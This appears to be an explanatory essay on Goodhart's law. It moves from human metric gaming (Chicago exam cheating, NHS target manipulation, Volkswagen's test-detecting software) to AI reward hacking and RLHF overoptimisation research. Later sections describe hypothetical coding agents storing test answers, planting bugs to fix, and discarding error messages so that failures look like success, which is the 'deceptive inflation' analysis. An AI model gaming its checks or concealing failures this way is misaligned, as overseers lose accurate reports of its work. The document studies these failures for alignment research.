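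The true figure is probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt tested their method by altering real answers, it caught only 4 per cent of cases in which they changed three answers in a row for a quarter of a class. It missed more than 40 per cent of cases in which they changed six answers for half the class. It was also unlikely to detect teachers who gave pupils extra time. The method wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of simulated good teachers, whose pupils made gains as large as those from cheating but kept some of them the next year.

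In 2002 the district let Jacob and Levitt test the method on new results. Three to four weeks after the original exam, specially trained staff gave a different version to more than 100 classes and guarded the answer sheets closely (Jacob and Levitt, 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). The table shows each group's average gain since the previous year, in the exam's standard score units, on the original exam and then on the retest.

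| Classes | Reading, original | Reading, retest | Maths, original | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Odd answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without odd answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Random choice (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

More than half the reading gain in the most suspicious classes disappeared within a month, while classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept theirs. This is strong evidence that the method can distinguish cheating from good teaching. The district opened investigations into 29 classes. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one earlier case in a decade in which it had disciplined anyone for cheating on this exam.

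Cheating also increased with the stakes in low-scoring classes, where staff had more reason to worry. In classes one standard deviation below average, one of the two reforms raised the cheating rate on each test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 per cent. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. The threat of replacement was enough, since the district did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during the period.

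English health managers faced a similar threat. From 2001 the government publicly rated each National Health Service (NHS) trust, the body that runs a hospital or ambulance service, awarding up to three stars based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of badly rated trusts risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected evidence on how trusts responded.

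Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some managed only 40 per cent. In 2002–03, the first year in which this target was central to their ratings, even the worst reported almost 70 per cent. But inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. Normally the number of responses tails off gradually as times get longer. The suspicious records had a spike at eight minutes, which suggests that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to meet the target. Trusts could also improve their figures without falsifying anything, because the rules were unclear about when the clock started and what counted as life-threatening. The share of emergency calls that trusts put in that category ranged from less than 10 per cent to more than 50 per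 cent.

Hospitals altered waiting lists too. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had made improper adjustments, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following a mistaken procedure made some of the adjustments, while others looked deliberate. Audit Commission spot checks at 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could show that trusts altered records but not how much of the national improvement came from these changes.

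### Choosing easier cases

A surgeon can lower their death rate without falsifying any records by operating on fewer people who are likely to die. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These "report cards" adjusted for how ill the patients were, but analysts can adjust only for what is recorded. Two patients with diabetes may look the same in the data even though the surgeon can see that one is much sicker.

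Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give two further reasons for surgeons to avoid sick patients even if the risk adjustment is right on average. Weak surgeons do almost as well as good ones on healthy patients, so they can hide their weakness by treating healthier people. A few unlucky deaths can also hurt a surgeon's reputation more than a few lucky survivals help it. Bevan and Hood point out that when death rates are about 2 per cent, a single extra death changes a surgeon's annual figure dramatically.

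Bypass death rates alone can't show whether this is happening. Suppose 800 healthier patients each have a 2 per cent risk of dying with surgery, and 200 sicker patients each have a 10 per cent risk with surgery and a 20 per cent risk without. If surgeons operate on everyone, 36 people die and the death rate for surgery is 3.6 per cent. If they turn away the sicker patients, the rate falls to 2 per cent, but 56 people die in all.

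Earlier studies of New York had found dramatic improvements in the quality of care. Dranove and colleagues objected that these studies looked only at patients who had bypass surgery. They followed all elderly Americans in the public Medicare programme who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can decline a bypass patient but have little influence over who has a heart attack. Dranove and colleagues then compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states.

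Dranove and colleagues found that bypass surgery became more common in the two states but shifted towards healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially among sicker patients. One benefit, NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* reports, was that a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. The researchers concluded that the harm outweighed this benefit, at least in the short run.

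Unlike the earlier studies, this one can detect harm to patients who never appear on a report card. It can't show why a particular surgeon refused a particular patient, though in a survey cited by Dranove and colleagues 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. The result also holds only if nothing else changed heart care in those two states at the same time. Because the data end in 1994, only about two years after Pennsylvania's first report card, they can't reveal slower improvements in surgical quality.

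Jacob and Levitt cite research showing that schools under pressure placed more pupils in special education, and that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during official testing periods. In England, critics alleged that some ambulance services moved depots from the countryside into towns, where patients are easier to reach within eight minutes.

### Recognising the test

Volkswagen changed how its cars ran during emissions tests, rather than altering records or choosing easier cases. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software in some diesel cars that detected an emissions test and switched on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The agency's first notice, in September 2015, covered about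 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015).

The laboratory tests measured the right pollutant, but even perfectly accurate measurements could have missed Volkswagen's deception. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes how it came to light. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from cars in use and found more nitrogen oxides than expected. This didn't prove deception, since a car may pollute more on the road simply because road driving is more demanding. The cause became clear only when regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation and it admitted that the cars had a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

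People can do the same without software if they know when the measurement will take place. In surveys by the British Medical Association, doctors reported that hospitals commonly brought in extra staff and cancelled operations in the week when the government measured emergency waiting times. Patients who came that week may really have been seen faster, but the figures were a misleading guide to the rest of the year.

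### Neglected work

In the clearest English case of neglect, a major hospital's eye department cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target, to meet a waiting-time target for new patients. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher. A target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours also led some practices to refuse to book appointments further ahead, according to a voter who confronted Tony Blair about it in 2005.

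Such cases show that neglect can do serious harm, but not how common it is. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined this for the target that emergency patients should wait no more than four hours. They used data from all 155 English hospital trusts to look for gaming and for effort diverted from unmeasured work. Waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the predicted harmful side effects.

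This seriously challenges the pessimists, because the study covered every trust, not just those that had attracted an inquiry. It doesn't contradict the eye department case, which involved a different target. It also doesn't rule out tricks that hospital data wouldn't show. For example, inspectors found that some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Those visits would count as successes in the hospital's waiting-time records. An average across 155 trusts can also hide bad behaviour at a few of them.

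Figures on VoxEU, an economic policy site, show a clear spike in emergency waits just under four hours in 2011–13, much like the one in the ambulance records. Staff could have produced this spike by hurrying to treat patients as the deadline approached or by writing down the wrong time, and its shape doesn't show which they did.

Patients' accounts suggest that the improvement was real but smaller than hospitals reported. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department. In a national survey, only 77 per cent of patients said they had, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but that wouldn't easily explain the eight-point increase.

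Planned treatment allows a better comparison, because Scotland had the same kind of health service without the target regime. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared the shares of patients on the two countries' waiting lists who had waited more than 6, 9 and 12 months. The results varied between published and unpublished data, but both showed that the English regime reduced long waits relative to Scotland. The University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* reports that shorter waits, which the policy didn't focus on, also fell, which counts against the suspicion that hospitals merely moved the longest-waiting patients ahead of everyone else.

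The comparison with Scotland can separate the effect of English policy from changes common to both countries, but it can't separate the effect of targets from that of England's other actions at the time. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* also associates the shorter waits of the 2000s with an increase in the supply of care. Waiting lists also don't measure the quality of treatment. Graham Cookson's study, described in OHE's *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*, found that the targets cut waiting times but worsened other measures of quality, such as readmission rates. His finding and Kelman and Friedman's can both be right, because he studied waiting-time targets more broadly and they studied those for emergency care.

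In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) answered no and argued that targets had brought real improvements in care.

### Why did some measures improve the service?

Chicago's probation rule and England's four-hour target both had high stakes and a sharp cut-off, so those features don't explain the difference. The English regime shortened waits while some trusts were falsifying their records.

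How much harder it is to improve than to fake improvement probably matters more. An English hospital could see patients sooner by reorganising its work or adding staff. A Chicago teacher whose pupils were years behind had until May to bring them up to standard, but could change a few answers in minutes. Jacob and Levitt's data support this explanation. Cheating was 65 per cent less likely in classes that combined two grades, where the teacher would have had to falsify two different exams. It was about 50 per cent more likely where teachers supervised their own pupils' exam. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because only third-grade teachers were allowed to supervise their own pupils and they may have differed in other ways.

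It also matters whether the people being judged can choose their cases. An emergency department has to treat whoever arrives, apart from tricks like the ambulance queue, but a heart surgeon can turn a patient down. Death rates therefore need much better adjustment for how ill the patients are than waiting times do.

Another advantage of measuring waiting times is that actually cutting a wait helps the patient even if nothing else improves. An exam mark is valuable mainly as a sign of what a pupil has learned, and much of the gain under high-stakes testing doesn't carry over to other exams in the same skills, according to research that Jacob and Levitt cite. But measuring the right thing isn't enough if it happens only at a recognisable time and place. Regulators measured the nitrogen oxides they cared about, but Volkswagen's cars detected the test and reduced their emissions to pass it, then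 emitted more on the road.

Control of the records is the easiest of these conditions to change. Chicago delivered the exams to schools a week or two in advance and let staff handle the completed answer sheets, and English trusts supplied much of the data for their own ratings. Jacob and Levitt thought that the safeguards already used for American university entrance exams could greatly reduce answer-changing at fairly low cost. They were less hopeful about preventing other ways of raising scores, such as schools giving pupils more calories on test days, which other researchers had documented.

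## Why does stronger optimisation widen the gap?

A Chicago teacher who wanted higher marks had one class and one exam a year. A developer can have a coding agent write a thousand versions of the log-in program overnight and keep the highest scorer, or train the agent on millions of scored attempts. Both methods are forms of *optimisation*, a search for options that score well, which gets stronger with each extra candidate or training step. AI researchers call the measure that guides the search a *proxy* because it stands in for what people care about. Stronger optimisation usually raises the proxy, but its effect on substantive performance depends on why the two differ.

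### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law, and all of them can affect the log-in program.

In the *regressional* form, an evaluator who picks the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for luck. If a few of the fifty tests are unreliable, the highest-scoring of a thousand programs is probably good, but it probably also got lucky on those tests.

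The *extremal* form occurs when optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the score rewards speed. Among the programs people ordinarily write, faster ones may tend to be better designed. But a secure log-in program scrambles each password with a deliberately slow calculation, which the fastest possible program leaves out. Sometimes the relationship was always curved and only looked straight over the observed range. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional and extremal failures to interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

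*Causal* failures happen when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Careful programmers write more comments, so well-commented programs tend to be better. If the user rewards comments, the agent can add them without fixing any faults. Choosing the best-commented program from an existing set could still work, because those comments still reflect the programmer's care. Storing the answers to the fifty tests is also a causal failure, since it sets the score directly.

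The *adversarial* form needs a second party with goals of its own. An agent trained to promote a particular payment company could add that company's code only to its highest-scoring programs, so that a user who chooses the program with the top score also gets the company's code. The reward itself may also create the conflict. For example, a coding agent rewarded for each bug it fixes could plant bugs to fix. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

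*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticises these categories, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because a proxy with only regressional error remains useful however hard anyone optimises it.

### Selecting for luck

To see why, let a program's score be $M = S + E$, where $S$ is its substantive performance and $E$ is an error. Assume that $S$ and $E$ are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The user sees only that $M = m$. Since $S$ and $E$ have the same distribution and count equally towards the total, there is no reason to expect either to have contributed more. Their expected values are equal and add up to $m$, so

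$$E[S \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2}$$

If their variances differ, substance accounts for the share $\sigma_S^2/(\sigma_S^2+\sigma_E^2)$ of an above-average score.

Scores in this example have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best of 10 programs scores about $1.54 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.18$ on average, and half of that is substance. The last column of the table shows the result if the user could see substance and choose by it.

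| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's substance | Gap | Substance if visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap more than doubles between 10 candidates and 1,000, but the user still gets a better program each time. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this form cannot be avoided with an inexact metric, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule. These claims concern different losses. A user who knows the two distributions can halve every score to get an accurate estimate of substance. But halving leaves the ranking unchanged, so the user still picks the same program and the difference between the third and last columns remains.

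The overestimate matters when someone takes a score at face value. A shop that needs a substance of 2 and releases any program scoring above 3 would release the highest-scoring of 100 programs, even though that program's expected substance is only 1.77.

### When a few errors are enormous

The reassuring part of that result depends on the shape of the error's distribution. A program could score 10 with a substance of 5 and an error of 5, or with an average substance of 0 and an error of 10. Standard normal densities are proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}$, so the first combination has a density proportional to $e^{-25}$ and the second to $e^{-50}$, which makes the first about 72 billion times as likely.

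If the density of large errors instead falls only as the fourth power of their size, the likelihood of the even split is proportional to $e^{-12.5}/5^4$ and that of the all-error combination to $1/10^4$, so the all-error combination is about 17,000 times as likely. A program that scores 10 is then almost certainly an ordinary program with a huge error. Expected substance at an extreme score $m$ is then roughly $4/m$, or about 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.2 at a score of 20. With normal errors, it would be 5 and 10 at those scores.

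Errors this large could occur if the user measured speed in log-ins per second and a rare program interfered with the clock. They couldn't occur on a test suite with a maximum score of 50, although a program with stored answers could still get full marks there.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses how the correlation between score and goal changes among the top-scoring options. It calls Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation becomes useless and strong if further optimisation becomes harmful. If the errors are normally distributed, this correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors are exponentially distributed and the goal has an upper limit, the goal reaches a plateau. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the correlation turns negative.

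For thick-tailed errors, they suggest a limit on how selective an evaluator should be. A correlation of 0.9 between score and goal would justify picking roughly the top half of the candidates, and 0.99 the top 14 per cent. Picking the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply to normal errors, and they assume that the error is independent of the goal. If the error does depend on the goal, and varies most widely among the worst options, selecting for high scores can drive the expected value of the goal down without limit.

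Developers hope that the drift penalty in RLHF will prevent such outcomes. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $Q(x)$ is the old model's probability of producing output $x$ and $P(x)$ is the new model's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve.

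Suppose, for example, that one in a billion of the old model's outputs earns a reward above 1,000, and one in a billion billion earns more than a million. A new model that earns more than 1,000 on one per cent of its outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by at least 10 with a divergence of about 0.15. A model that instead earns more than a million on one in 100,000 outputs also raises the average by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003. If the old model's chance of earning a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, both changes would have a divergence of about 10.

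The reward can therefore grow without limit while the penalty approaches zero and the outputs are on average no more useful than before. The theorem shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both reward and drift, which leaves room for real improvement. They also prove that relaxing the penalty lets true value grow without limit if true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. They concede that the error doesn't seem to be independent in practice, whereas the theorem about the penalty's failure doesn't require independence.

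Kwa and colleagues then examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for text with extreme rewards found little, and a model that produced the highest-scoring text from that search one per cent of the time would have gained only 0.026 in average reward at a divergence of 13. The catastrophic case therefore looks unlikely for these two reward models, but other kinds of reward, such as speed or profit, may have heavier tails.

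*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. It argues that the error can grow in any quality the proxy omits, so the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default. Since nobody can identify in advance the point at which the proxy will fail, the paper calls for a principled limit on optimisation.

Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover only specific families of distributions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), by Majka and El-Mhamdi, extends the theory to errors that aren't independent of the goal. But neither paper can establish how the error is distributed in a real system. Leaving a quality out of the measure allows error but doesn't by itself make the error's tail heavy, and not knowing the tail isn't evidence that it is heavy. The argument about the breaking point is stronger,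 but a developer who can't predict that point may still be able to notice it during training by watching a second measure outside the reward, provided that the second measure doesn't share the first one's errors.

### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that would be safe under any optimisation at all. Their agent follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward from policy $\pi$. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

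$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and a change that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In one of their examples, a household values three clean rooms equally but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic and bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this proxy is unhackable. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the household would prefer. The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns more reward than always cleaning only the kitchen, but is worth half as much to the household.

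Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Baker's model helps explain why. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each reward corresponds to an arrow. Random policies make small changes in behaviour possible in every direction, so unless the two arrows point the same way, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other.

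The definition counts one wrongly ordered pair of policies as failure, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to reach either policy, so the result does not prove that every imperfect proxy is dangerous. In Baker's model, a one-degree angle between the arrows makes a proxy hackable, but the best bonus on that proxy still achieves 99.97 per cent of the ideal result. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive for a similar reason.

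Skalse and colleagues make several of these criticisms themselves. Their definition treats a policy with a low proxy score and high true value as a problem, although an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

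The result also changes if the agent has fewer policies to choose from. For any finite set of policies that includes at least two with different behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks some policies above others without exactly matching the true reward's ranking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired proxy, and proves that the proxy is unhackable between them. This guarantee is much weaker than safety under any optimisation, but it may be enough for a developer deciding whether to replace one model with another.

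### What happened to reward models under pressure?

Measuring how far real proxies can be optimised before they fail would take human judgements at every step of training, which are too expensive to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label the better output in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

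They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases they measured distance from the original model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and the gold score followed the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 outputs. Beyond that, the winner gets worse by the gold model's standard while the proxy's opinion of it keeps improving. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000.

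Normally distributed, independent error can't produce a fall like this, as the earlier table shows. Gao and colleagues associate $\alpha$ with the regressional form and attribute $\beta$ mostly to the extremal form, in which optimisation reaches outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. They thought their models were too weak to show the adversarial form, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

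Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so failed more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier, though this may have depended on the settings. Because the gold model's scores were treated as the truth, the curves leave out any mistakes that human judges would have made.

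The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

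Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If that holds more widely, extra data brings sharply diminishing returns, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 41 per cent as $M$ goes from a thousand to a million.

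For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the data barely distinguish the two. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the two larger proxies, the difference between the formula and $\log M$ was statistically significant when the gold model's choices contained no noise.

Aouad and colleagues support the formula with a theorem for independent, normally distributed rewards. It limits the possible gain to

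$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given request. Up to about $K = \log(pM)$, more optimisation can raise the limit. Beyond that, only more data can. The formula gives developers a rough answer to how far they should optimise, but it describes a ceiling rather than a fall. In the theorem's own construction, the proxy makes the best possible use of the data, and loosening the limit on $K$ never reduces the expected true reward. The falls in Gao and colleagues' curves must come from proxies that learn less perfectly. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as tests still to do, so their result is so far about selecting among a model's existing outputs.

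### When is harder optimisation harmless?

With light-tailed, independent errors, optimising harder is harmless as long as nobody mistakes the score for the goal. Maier and colleagues describe a second favourable case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, where the goal has a heavier tail than the error. An extreme score then usually comes from an extremely good option. If one log-in program in a thousand were vastly better than the rest and test errors were always small, searching through more programs would be worthwhile.

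A limit on the size of the error gives a stronger guarantee, because it needs no assumption about independence or tails. Suppose no program's score differs from its substance by more than $\delta$. The program with the most substance then scores at most $\delta$ below its substance, and the top scorer scores at least as high. Since the top scorer's own substance is at most $\delta$ below its score, it is within $2\delta$ of the best substance available, however many candidates there are. The limit has to cover every program the search could reach, including those that exploit the tests, and checking a sample of ordinary programs can't establish that.

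For some tasks $\delta$ is zero. If the user wants a list in alphabetical order, a short program can check that the output is in order and contains the same entries as the original. Any output that passes is correct, however hard the agent searched for it, provided that the agent can't alter the checker.

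## What does training on a partial view teach an AI system?

A user who judges a coding agent by a log of its work doesn't see everything that matters, unlike a program that checks whether a list is in alphabetical order. The agent's own commands also affect what goes into the log, so the agent can score better by changing what the user sees. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards when the agent sees the whole state of a computer and the evaluator sees only part of it.

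### How a belief becomes a reward

In their model, the agent's work is a sequence of states $s$, such as "drivers installed, second package failed". Each state has a reward, and the total over the sequence is the true return $G(s)$, which is the agent's substantive performance. The evaluator sees only the observations $O(s)$ that the states produce, such as lines in a log. Different sequences can produce the same log, so the evaluator forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, the probability of each possible sequence $s'$ given what the log shows. The return as it looks to the evaluator is the average true return under that belief:

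$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

This evaluator has the right values and would score every sequence correctly if they knew which one had happened. They lack only information.

The evaluator compares pairs of logs, and the chance of preferring one follows the usual RLHF formula, with $G_{\text{obs}}$, the return as it appears to the evaluator, as the score. Given enough comparisons, a developer can infer the differences in $G_{\text{obs}}$ from how often each log wins. Ordinary RLHF treats these as differences in true return because it assumes that the evaluator saw everything. The reward model therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to an added constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true return of policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average $G_{\text{obs}}$. People want the policy with the highest $J$, but training selects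 the one with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

### A failure that leaves no trace

The following example has the same structure as one of theirs, with simpler numbers. Suppose an agent has to install a piece of software, and the installation succeeds half the time. The agent can run the ordinary command, which logs either a success or an error. It can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves the log empty. Or it can skip the installation, which also leaves the log empty.

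A success is worth 10 to the user and a reported failure 0. A concealed failure is worth −2, because the user will discover the problem later without an error message to explain it. An untouched machine is worth 4, perhaps because the old version still works. On seeing a silent log, the evaluator gives probability $h$ to a concealed failure and $1-h$ to an untouched machine. The silent log therefore looks worth $-2h + 4(1-h) = 4 - 6h$, and a policy of concealing failures looks worth

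$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 6h) = 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 6h)$$

Reporting failures looks worth 5, which is also its true worth.

| What the agent does | True worth | Looks worth if $h = 0.25$ | Looks worth if $h = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries and reports any failure | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tries and conceals any failure | 4 | 6.25 | 4.3 |
| Leaves the machine untouched | 4 | 2.5 | −1.4 |

Training rewards concealment whenever $h$ is below 2/3, the point at which a silent log looks no better than an error message. The chance of success doesn't affect this threshold, because concealing and reporting differ only when the installation fails. Concealing also looks better than leaving the machine untouched, however suspicious the evaluator is, because a failed installation produces the same silent log as an untouched machine and a successful one produces a better log.

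An evaluator with $h = 0.25$ may have been right at first, if a quarter of the silent logs it saw then did hide a failure. Training then produces an agent that tries every time and conceals every failure, so every silent log now hides one. The evaluator's belief was accurate for the old agent, but acting on it made it wrong. Goodhart's central banks had a similar problem, because the relationships they relied on broke down once they acted on them.

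Lang and colleagues tested their own version on a simulated evaluator. In this version, the agent should conceal failures when $h$ is below $5/(5+r)$, where $r$ is how much worse a concealed failure is than a reported one. When the researchers varied $h$ and $r$, the trained agents switched exactly at this threshold.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For any sequence of states, the *overestimation error* $E^+$ is how far $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* $E^-$ is how far $G_{\text{obs}}$ is below $G$, or zero if it isn't. $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ are the averages of these errors over the state sequences that a policy $\pi$ produces.

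A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher. The agent that conceals its failures meets this definition when $h = 0.25$. After a failure, its log looks worth 2.5 when the true value is −2, an error of 4.5. This happens half the time, so its average overestimation error is 2.25, compared with zero for the agent that reports failures.

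Lang and colleagues call this deceptive because they follow a definition of deception as systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require an intention to mislead, and the concealing agent may not know that anyone reads the log.

*Overjustification* is the opposite failure, in which the agent sacrifices real value to stop the evaluator from underrating it. A policy shows overjustification relative to a reference policy if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student instead describes the work in detail for the whole hour, the adviser is better informed but they have no time left to plan.

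The installation example produces overjustification if the chance of success falls to 30 per cent. Trying and reporting the result is then worth 3, while leaving the machine untouched is worth 4, so the agent should leave it untouched. But that produces a silent log, which looks worth −1.4 to an evaluator with $h = 0.9$. Trying and concealing failure looks worth about 2, and trying openly looks worth 3, so training favours the open attempt. The agent makes an attempt that isn't worth making, only to show that it isn't hiding a failed one. A more trusting evaluator wouldn't solve this problem, because training favours concealment when $h$ is below $2/3$, and no value of $h$ makes leaving the machine untouched look best with these numbers.

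In another example from the paper, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent asks for detailed messages, which the evaluator doesn't want to read. A failure always appears in the log. With $r = 1$, the paper's formulas imply that a quiet success is worth 5 more than not trying, a success with detailed messages 4 more, and a failure 1 less. If half of attempts succeed, the agent's three options (not trying, trying quietly and trying with detailed messages) have these values, where $t$ is the probability the evaluator assigns to a quiet success when the log is empty.

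| What the agent does | True worth | Looks worth |
|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 2 | $2.5t - 0.5$ |
| Installs with detailed messages | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | $5t$ |

An evaluator with $t$ below 0.3 rewards the unwanted messages. One with $t$ above 0.3 rewards doing nothing, because an agent that never tries to install always produces the silent log that the evaluator takes as a sign of success. Installing quietly is the best option, but the evaluator doesn't rate it highest at any value of $t$.

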